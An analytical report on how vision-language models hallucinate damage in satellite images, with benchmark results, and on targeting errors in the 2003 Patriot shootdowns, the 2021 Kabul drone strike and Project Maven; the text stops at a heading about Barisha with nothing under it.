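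Counts that include lighter damage are more prone to error because overhead images are least reliable for identifying it. The deep-learning count for Gaza reached 168,170 damaged buildings by 2 March 2024, with 42% of them in its two lightest categories, slight and moderate.

UNOSAT's labels for Aleppo also leave out the zones it considered non-civilian, which is why Ramouse had no marks. A detector trained and tested on such labels may never have been scored on military buildings such as barracks or ammunition depots.

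## Vision-language models that report damage not in the image

A damage detector returns a score for an image of an ammunition depot even if nobody has tested it on depots. A vision-language model produces text, which may describe a collapsed roof or a burnt-out truck that the image does not show.

### From image to sentence

In a vision-language model, an encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers, which go into a language model together with the user's question. The language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each choice depends on both the image and the text so far, including the question. Once the model has written "the roof of the hangar has", "collapsed" becomes a likely next word even if the image shows little sign of it.

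Researchers can measure how much a model relies on text by withholding the image. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniEarth* with models that write captions for overhead images. VHM-7B, a model built for satellite imagery, scored 113.0 on a measure of how closely its captions matched reference captions. Without the image it still scored 112.1, so knowing how such captions usually read was nearly enough. GPT-4o's score fell from 151.9 to 51.5, so its captions depended far more on the image. In a damage report, a model like VHM-7B might well supply the usual debris and scorch marks for any building that the prompt describes as a strike site.

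Resizing an image can remove small objects before the language model processes it. *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemma 3 on photographs of the 2020 Beirut explosion. Gemma 3 takes images resized to 896 by 896 pixels. If an analyst gives it a satellite image 4,000 pixels wide, in which each pixel covers half a metre, a building 20 metres wide shrinks from 40 pixels to nine, and a two-metre hole in its roof shrinks from four pixels to less than one. The model still produces an answer about the hole, but bases it on what is typical because the resized image no longer shows the damage.

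A model asked "How bad is the damage to the hangar?" may report damage to an intact hangar because the question assumes there is some. Forced choices cause a related problem. One prompt in *Recov-Vision* (2025), a study of street-view images taken after a disaster, requires a true-or-false answer on each of nine points, including structural damage and exterior debris, and allows no other text. If a tree hides the wall, the model still has to choose true or false because it has no "cannot tell" option.

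An analyst can set a threshold on a detector's score, even though the score is flawed. A vision-language model's statement that "the northern hangar has severe damage" reads the same whether the model gave the word "severe" a probability of 0.95 or 0.4. Many commercial systems do not show these probabilities, and those that do give them for words rather than claims, so the probability of one claim may be split among "destroyed", "collapsed" and "ruined". If an analyst asks the model how confident it is, the answer is just more generated text. People also readily pass on well-written text, and in 2026 a chatbot's false finding about a Chinese ship's cargo reached an operation.

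### Objects, attributes, locations and causes

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified the hallucinations in models' answers to 371 questions about overhead images. Four of its categories cover most of what can go wrong in a damage report. The examples below are hypothetical. The percentages show the share of answers with each kind of error, ranging from the lowest to the highest among eight models.

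| Kind of error | Example in a damage report | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | A burnt-out launcher where the image shows bare ground | 26–44% |
| Wrong attribute | A dark but intact roof described as collapsed | 21–34% |
| Wrong location | A real crater at the north end of a runway placed at the south end | 9–16% |
| Wrong cause | A building that a demolition crew pulled down, attributed to an air strike | 0–4% |

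A model that names the wrong cause of damage makes a mistake like that of an analyst who misreads a correct detection. But the model states the observation and the inference in the same sentence, so the reader cannot easily tell them apart. Developers still want models to explain causes. *Integrating segmentation and vision language model* presents BDAChat, which compares satellite images of a single structure over time, grades the damage and interprets its cause.

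The figure for causes is probably low because most of the questions were about positions, counts and visible features. When Fu and colleagues asked models directly what had caused a disaster, the best model chose the right answer 51% of the time.

Between 47% and 61% of the answers in the study by Liu and colleagues contained at least one hallucination. The rates are high partly because the models had to write out their reasoning, and any statement the image didn't support counted as a hallucination, even if the final answer was right. Longer answers have more room for such statements, which may be why LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, had a lower rate (48%) than Claude 3.7 (56%).

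Three other AI models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, judged the answers by majority vote. When two agreed, the third gave the same verdict in 79% to 93% of cases. This agreement is weaker evidence if the judges make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues also checked a sample against human judgements, and the three judges ranked in the same order.

The other models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-4B, Llama 3.2 90B and GeoZero. All eight models, like those in the other studies described here, date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

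### The OmniEarth benchmark

OmniEarth contains 9,275 images and 44,210 questions and instructions, divided into 28 tasks. Some of the images come from China's Jilin-1 satellites and were not public before, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. Most multiple-choice items come in five wordings to test whether a model's answer depends on the phrasing.

The hallucination task gives the model an image and several descriptions, of which between one and four are correct. The model earns a full point for choosing all the correct descriptions and nothing else, half a point for choosing only some of them, and no points if it chooses any false one. A model that picks every correct description of a port but also one that mentions a ship not in the image therefore scores zero.

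For damage assessment, models grade damage to buildings and roads from images taken before and after a disaster and judge whether emergency vehicles could get through. Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, with these scores in per cent:

| Model | Kind | Hallucination | Damage | Disaster cause | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 75.8 | 40.6 | 51.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 73.0 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
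| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 69.4 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 42.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | General | 69.2 | 32.6 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | General | 65.2 | 37.7 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General | 63.1 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 62.0 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General | 61.4 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | 52.0 | 31.9 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| GLM-4.6V | General | 15.2 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 35.9 |
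| EarthDial-RGB | Satellite | 37.8 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 39.6 |
| SkySenseGPT | Satellite | 34.8 | 29.8 | 18.3 | 28.4 |
| GeoChat | Satellite | 31.0 | 29.7 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
| VHM-7B | Satellite | 26.4 | 28.6 | 16.0 | 37.8 |
| EarthDial-MS | Satellite | 25.6 | 30.7 | 14.8 | 24.2 |
| GeoLLaVA-8K | Satellite | 19.9 | 25.8 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| GeoRSCLIP | Matching only | – | 32.1 | 41.3 | 57.8 |
| RemoteCLIP | Matching only | – | 32.0 | 22.6 | 47.6 |
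| SkyCLIP | Matching only | – | 30.4 | 24.2 | 15.4 |

(The study's text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its results list Claude Sonnet 4.)

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the best at rejecting false descriptions, but it answered only about two in five damage questions correctly. The other general models did little better on damage than the three systems that can only match an image to a caption. A good hallucination score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model grades damage. It also does not show how often a model invents things unprompted, because the task supplies the descriptions.

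The models built for satellite images did worse than nearly all the general ones on the hallucination task. Fu and colleagues suggest that repeated training on similar question formats taught these models to rely on the text. This fits the finding that their scores dropped only slightly when the image was missing.

A model may describe damage correctly without locating it reliably. When Fu and colleagues asked models to outline the area that had changed between two images, the best score was 12.8%, where 100% means a perfect match with the real outline. An ordinary change detector outputs locations on a map, so an analyst can at least check the right spot.

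The benchmark also simulates nine kinds of image degradation. Random noise and stray black or white pixels imitate a warm sensor and transmission errors. Two kinds of blur imitate poor focus and a moving platform. Haze, cloud and altered brightness or contrast stand for the atmosphere and the sun, while heavy compression and blank strips stand for storage limits and a failed sensor. For haze, each pixel's new value is

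I = J × t + A × (1 − t),

where J is the clean value, A the brightness of the haze and t the share of light that gets through. If rubble and an intact roof differ by 50 grey levels and t is 0.4, only 20 levels of difference remain. Smoke over a fresh target would do something similar.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on degraded images among the models that generate text, at 48.2%. The results don't include scores for the same questions on clean images, so they don't show how much of the failure the degradation caused. They also don't separate the effects of haze from those of other degradation, such as compression, which an analyst would want to know before trusting a model on smoky images.

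### Zooming in before answering

Liu and colleagues trace many hallucinations to two failures. In the first, which they call "cannot find", the model's attention spreads over the whole scene and misses the relevant spot. In the second, "cannot see clearly", the model attends to the right spot, but the object is too small or indistinct to recognise. Their method, RADAR, addresses both without retraining the model.

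RADAR uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the answer. These weights tend to be higher for conspicuous objects, so RADAR divides the attention each area receives under a specific question by the attention it receives under a general question about the scene. Suppose a question about a damaged pier gives the pier a weight of 0.06 and a large harbour crane 0.10, while the general question gives the pier 0.01 and the crane 0.10. The pier's ratio is 6 and the crane's is 1, so the pier stands out.

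If the high ratios are concentrated in one area, RADAR crops the image to that area. It then repeats the process inside the crop with a prompt about what is there, and may crop again. The model answers using both the close-up and the full image, so it can still interpret directions such as "north" and "left". If the attention stays diffuse, RADAR skips the crop, because zooming in on the wrong building could make a hallucination worse.

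With RADAR, the share of GeoZero's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 49.87% to 38.81%. Wrong attributes fell from 34% to 26%, invented objects from 33% to 28%, and wrong locations from 16% to 13%. On a separate set of real-world images, GeoZero's accuracy in counting objects rose from 15.7% to 20.5%. About four in five counts were still wrong, so it would be useless for tallying destroyed vehicles.

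The method needs access to the model's attention weights, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide. Damage assessors usually know the target's coordinates, so they can more simply crop the image themselves. This solves most of the "cannot find" problem, but cropping cannot restore detail that the satellite never recorded.

### Street photographs of the Beirut explosion

Patel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used Gemma 3 to help estimate the size of the 2020 explosion in Beirut's port from street-level photographs. The photographs show broken windows and walls that satellite images would not show. They also lose much less detail than satellite images when resized, because each view was 1,600 pixels wide, less than twice the model's input width. Good results on these photographs would not carry over to overhead images.

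The team built a test suite of 23 photographs with clear damage, labelled with 18 visual signs such as missing walls and damaged cars, to measure precision and recall. A second suite contained 25 photographs without visible damage, from New York, Albuquerque and Beirut before the explosion, to measure false positives. Two larger suites sampled the city evenly and matched photographs to engineers' assessments of 154 buildings. The paper gives no precision, recall or false-positive rate for any of the suites and refers readers to a companion study for the method's evaluation.

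Including a separate suite of undamaged images is good practice, because a model that reported damage everywhere would have perfect recall on the first suite. But the suite has only 25 images, so a model that raised no false alarms on it could still have a false-positive rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. In the example city where 2% of buildings were destroyed, a rate of 5% was enough to make most detections wrong.

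Undamaged streets in New York are also an easy test. Patel and colleagues list harder cases in Beirut, including windows left open in the heat, routine building work and damage from earlier wars. A model could correctly detect old shell marks but wrongly attribute them to the explosion.

The study does offer a way to get a score out of a language model. The prompt lists nine damage levels, numbered 0 to 8, and asks for a single digit. Instead of reading only the digit that the model picks, the researchers take the probability p it assigns to each of the nine and rescale them to add up to 1. They then compute the entropy,

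H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

which is 0 if all the probability falls on one level and about 3.17 if it is spread evenly over nine. A photograph with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three levels has an entropy of about 1.16. Its weight in the analysis is proportional to 1 / (1 + H), so it counts a little less than half as much as one with an entropy of 0.

This shows the model's uncertainty, which prose does not reliably do. But entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and checking whether they are calibrated requires comparing them with correct answers. If the model mistakes an open window for a broken one with high confidence, the formula gives that mistake more weight.

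The prompt also included each photograph's date and GPS coordinates. The researchers preferred the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 4- and 12-billion versions, partly because its damage estimates declined more smoothly with distance from the port. A model trained on text about the explosion could produce some of that pattern from the coordinates alone. Running the same photographs with false coordinates would help show how much the estimates depend on the images.

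Patel and colleagues estimated the explosive yield by combining the photographs with seismic records, the size of the crater and satellite radar. The photographs alone left the yield anywhere between 0.03 and 1.97 kilotons of TNT. Seismic records, which a hallucinated broken window cannot affect, narrowed it to between 0.16 and 0.71 kilotons.

### Generated images as training data

Vision-language systems can also generate images, which damage researchers are short of. In the disaster dataset xBD, the label for no damage is about 14 times as common as the label for total damage. In *Effective Damage Data Generation by Fusing Imagery with Human Knowledge* (2025), Wei, Ardiles-Cruz and colleagues from City College of New York and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to fill this gap with Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash. They gave the models example images and written definitions of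 four damage levels, then asked for scenes such as two small buildings with minor damage among forest and lakes.

Wei and colleagues report that wrong images are "the norm" in the early stages. They have people pick out these images and either correct them or use them as examples of what to avoid. To check quality, the team ran an existing damage classifier on 50 generated images. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.64, compared with 0.67 on real images and 0.56 and 0.46 on images from two older generators.

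The team takes the similar scores, 0.64 and 0.67, as a sign that the generated images resemble real ones. They may, but similar scores can have different causes. Errors on real images are mostly the classifier's own, while some errors on generated images may occur because the generator drew major damage when the prompt asked for minor damage.

That kind of error is the main risk in training on such pictures, because the requested damage level serves as the label. If a picture labelled "minor damage" shows a collapsed roof, training treats the hallucination as correct. The detector may then underrate the damage when it sees real collapsed roofs, and its numerical scores would not show that the mistake began with a language prompt.

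Scattered errors may do little harm in a large training set, but an image generator's errors are likely to reflect the associations it has learned. If it usually puts debris around destroyed buildings, a detector trained on its images can learn to rely on the debris. Models trained on real disaster images already tend to rate a building's damage by the state of its neighbours, and generated images could strengthen that tendency. Researchers who also tested the detector on generated images would miss the problem, because the test images would contain the same pattern.

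Reviewers could catch some of these errors by grading each picture without seeing the prompt. Testing a damage detector only on real images would show whether training on the synthetic pictures made it better or worse, which Wei and colleagues had not yet tested at the time of their paper. They are open about where their pictures come from, but a label such as "synthetic" is useful only if it stays attached when others reuse the data.

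## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Kabul drone strike of 2021

Soldiers and analysts misidentified targets long before they used AI models. Two well-documented cases help separate the errors that automation adds from those that people make anyway. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. In Kabul in 2021, a team watching drone video mistook an aid worker for a bomber. According to official accounts, the mistake came from how people interpreted the video and intelligence, not from software. The Kabul case also involves a mistaken assessment of what the strike had hit, whereas the Patriot cases concern only target identification.

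### A Tornado returning to base

Patriot tracks objects by radar and guides missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion it was used to defend against ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The software classified objects by programmed criteria such as flight profile.

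The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They sent an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as the rules of engagement allowed, killing both men aboard.

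The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The software counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so when the crew checked IFF, they were repeating a test that had contributed to the label. A second IFF mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace.

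Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, but not spotting false alarms. The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. Its investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working IFF would have prevented the shootdown, but also listed the classification criteria, the training and the battery's isolation as contributing factors.

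### Two accounts of the F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

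John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who led a study of the human causes of the shootdowns, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that radar interference had produced a false track, and there was no missile. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. An officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The first available launcher then fired automatically. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, its seeker detected White's jet instead.

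According to Central Command, people chose to fire because several sites agreed, while Hawley's account is that nobody meant to fire at that moment. Hawley has a stake in this reading because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but he also spoke to members of the Army's own inquiry. On either account, the safeguard was weaker than it looked. The agreement between the batteries added little if the same interference or software weakness had misled both, and the second look depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

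### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The military's encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

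The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Measured against sorties, that is an error rate of about 0.005%. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. If the batteries had fired on one sortie in every thousand, they would have attacked 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles. These figures count only the mistakes that ended in a launch, and many of the sorties may never have come near a battery.

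Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this, so crews had little basis for doubting it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley finds automation bias among the operators but puts much of the responsibility on the developers, trainers and commanders who had shaped their jobs.

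The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and used scenarios like the two shootdowns to teach crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

### How the Navy used similar technology

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defence system. Both can identify a threat and fire without human approval, although a person can stop them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors take part in identifying a radar track, and they can identify it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

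A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short, it tells sailors to assume the contact is an enemy. A crew following that advice with one minute to decide might have fired on the Tornado too.

The Navy's approach also failed to prevent a much deadlier mistake. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. If they had relied on the system's information, they would have had no reason to fire.

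A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one. The crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the carrier group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had just faced a volley of Houthi drones and missiles. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Janes, they also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake.

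The comparison shows that two services can give people very different roles in similar systems. Which arrangement is safer remains unclear, because ships and land batteries face different traffic and Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either.

### An aid worker's day in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans in an attack at the airport. Three days later, a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack (Mahshie, 2021, *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*).

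General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, described the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some of it conflicted with drone footage, but it repeatedly indicated that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones were monitoring a compound linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. and someone there handed over a bag.

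Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an American aid organisation, was using the car for work. He picked up another man with a bag and drove to a compound where the organisation had its office. Late in the morning, three men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, the Americans received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. That afternoon, the American cell watched men load the boot with what it took for explosives. According to Coffee or Die, the jugs held water. Ahmadi dropped off his passengers one by one and backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport. When a man approached the car, the American cell took him for a co-conspirator.

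Each reading was possible but depended on the link made that morning between the car and the threat. Once the cell believed the Corolla carried attackers, a heavy jug looked like a bomb component. It was reasonable to suspect the first compound, since someone launched rockets from there the next day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, saw no reason to question the intelligence itself. In remarks that Janes quotes, he said the failure was probably in connecting it to "that house, and that car".

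The cell had eight hours, compared with the Patriot crew's one minute. McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but he also said the cell had no time to learn the normal "pattern of life" around its target. More hours of the same overhead video gave the cell more ambiguous actions to interpret but did not reveal who Ahmadi was.

At 4:53 p.m. a Hellfire missile hit the car and killed ten civilians. The civilian-protection group CIVIC (2021) identifies them as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five younger children. The cell had reported only two adult men at the scene. According to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021), the cell's members found partly obscured figures moving in the compound when they reviewed the footage, and Said's review faulted the failure to notice a child just before the strike.

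### The fireball as proof

That same day, U.S. Central Command (2021) announced that it had eliminated an imminent threat. It said "significant secondary explosions" from the car indicated "a substantial amount of explosive material". A general repeated this at a Pentagon briefing that CNN (2021) carried the next day.

The camera correctly recorded a fireball larger than a Hellfire missile alone would normally produce, so the error was in how the footage was interpreted. The first investigation concluded only that explosives or the car's fuel tank might have contributed. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause, although it could not rule out a small amount of explosives.

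Suppose a large fireball follows 90% of strikes on cars full of explosives but also 30% of strikes on cars parked near fuel or gas. Seeing one multiplies the odds of explosives by three. Someone who thought explosives 90% likely before the strike should raise that to 96%, while someone who started at 20% should reach only 43%. Both updates are correct, and the results differ only because the two people started with different beliefs. The fireball was therefore a poor check on the earlier belief, especially since the first statement mentioned no other explanation for the fireball.

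Central Command acknowledged possible civilian deaths about six hours after the Kabul strike but continued to defend it. The NZ Herald reports that the Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after a New York Times investigation of video evidence challenged its account.

### What the inspector general recommended

Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The published summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of the law of war. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it.

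The summary recommends procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. It does not say how anyone should challenge a strike team's judgement, and it does not mention using a red team to argue against that judgement, as American defence organisations now do elsewhere. The full report is classified.

The Intercept (2021) raises the separate objection that evidence sufficient to justify a deadly strike is often "razor thin". If the rules allow a strike on such evidence, a less biased team could still kill the wrong person.

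### Testing what automation adds

Confirmation bias can begin with any belief, including one based on a tip or an earlier attack, while automation bias begins with a machine's output. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would have made the same mistake without that output. The crew that shot down the Tornado probably would not have, because only the missile symbol gave them a reason to fire in self-defence. The *Vincennes* crew made their mistake despite correct information from the machine. In Kabul, a tip about a common type of car was enough to start the chain of errors.

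The two biases can also reinforce each other. If software had flagged Ahmadi's car that morning, the strike cell might have spent the day finding support for the flag. Investigators would then find that the errors began with a false detection, but they could not conclude from that alone that the cell would have cleared the car without the software.

A fair test would give the same video to two randomly chosen groups of analysts, one with the software and one without. Suppose the unassisted group wrongly flags 12 of 100 harmless cars and the assisted group wrongly flags 15. The software has added a net three errors, even if it marked all 15 cars. If the assisted group flags eight, the software has prevented a net four errors, although it may still have caused some of the eight. The test would also need to include real threats and count how many each group misses, since analysts could avoid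 every false alarm by flagging nothing.

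## Project Maven's object detection and the Barisha strike of 2019

The Pentagon has not published any trial comparing analysts working with and without Project Maven, its programme for detecting objects in drone video and satellite images. It keeps Maven's budget secret and has for years exempted the programme from freedom-of-information requests, as Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Most of what outsiders know comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, based on hundreds of interviews. She discloses that during the 2019 American raid in Syria in which the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a strike followed. The case concerns target identification rather than damage assessment.

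### Detectors for drone video

By 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a team of five people who stared at a video feed all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted software to do the first search. For a demonstration, a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work was impressed and approved Project Maven in April 2017. Its public purpose was to sort footage, but Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use it for targeting, according to Manson's book extract *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026).

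To train such a detector, people label objects in thousands of video frames, and the model learns which patterns of pixels go with each label. Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). The objects were often tiny. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson says that some covered as few as three pixels, and that Microsoft, one of the contractors, at one point gave up on finer categories than people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the software could not. The Pentagon had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, which a detector that labels them all "person" cannot do.

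The team installed its first detectors at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. The special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. A Maven contractor later helped the troops get some value from the software, and during one live raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, Kraus reports, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

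Cukor deliberately sent barely tested systems into active wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them and to teach soldiers when to trust them. Real footage does improve a detector, but the people in that footage bear part of the risk until the detector gets better. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

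### One map for many feeds

At first, users saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used for drone video. Cukor wanted a single map of the battlefield, where a user could click a white dot to get the coordinates of a possible target. Google had been expected to build something like it, but more than 3,000 of its employees protested its part in Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. The data company Palantir built the map instead. It became the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines detections with drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data.

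The detectors and the map are separate products. The incident register in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* names Palantir as the developer in the Barisha case, but Manson says the AI itself came from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others.

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting, and Maven's developers started training models on satellite images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg report on one exercise that summer. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers at the command post agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Georgetown University's CSET study *Building the Tech Coalition* credits the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises with turning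 the prototype into a working system.

A map that combines many feeds can make a detection more reliable, since a radar return from the same spot is separate evidence that something is there. But if a dot based on one blurred image looks the same as a dot based on three sources, users may not see how weak the evidence is. The pace may also leave them little time to check. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

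An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models to the platform had raised it to 5,000. If 1% of targets were misidentified, mistakes would rise from less than one a day to 50. By March 2026 the system had more than 25,000 user accounts, and American forces were using it in the war with Iran.

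### What the accuracy figures measure

*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats two often-quoted figures from the 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the summary, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary adds that the training data came mostly from deserts and that the success rate fell in other landscapes.

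Manson's book gives a lower figure. According to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation by the news site Bot Mutiny, the first generation of models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Manson also covers military AI for Bloomberg, so the book and the 2024 report may share sources.

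| Published figure | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% for Maven, 84% for analysts | Tests reported in 2024 | How many false detections each made |
| More than half of detections wrong | Early use in Somalia | How many people and vehicles the software missed |
| Below 30%, at times below 10% | First models in unfamiliar terrain | Whether "accuracy" means precision or recall |

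The 60% figure sounds like recall. If so, it doesn't show how often a white dot marks nothing. The Somali figure does, because it means that precision was below 50%. Treating the two as measurements of one detector would be a mistake, since they come from different years and models.

The comparison with analysts also leaves out speed. Suppose 1,000 satellite images each show one missile launcher, and analysts have time to search only 200 of them. If they find 84% of the launchers in those images, they find 168. Software that searches all 1,000 images and finds 60% of the launchers finds 600. But if more than half its detections are wrong, it also produces over 600 false detections, and somebody has to check more than 1,200 in total.

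Soldiers are supposed to combine the software with human judgement, and neither percentage measures how well the two perform together. If analysts miss 16% of objects, the software misses 40%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 6.4%, so together they can find almost 94%. But if the software finds only what analysts would have found without it, the combination does no better than the 84% that analysts find alone. The person in the bushes shows that Maven sometimes found what people missed, but not how often.

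Maven's models have almost certainly improved since then. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they were poor at recognising tanks and performed badly in snow. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the long armoured column heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the models overnight. By May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. Ukrainian forces once hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans reported it as a mobile missile launcher. These numbers show that the system was useful, but they don't measure how many of the locations were right. Manson warns that the early failures do not represent today's algorithms, but in March 2026 she was still asking for concrete examples of where they are and aren't reliable.

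### The van at Barisha

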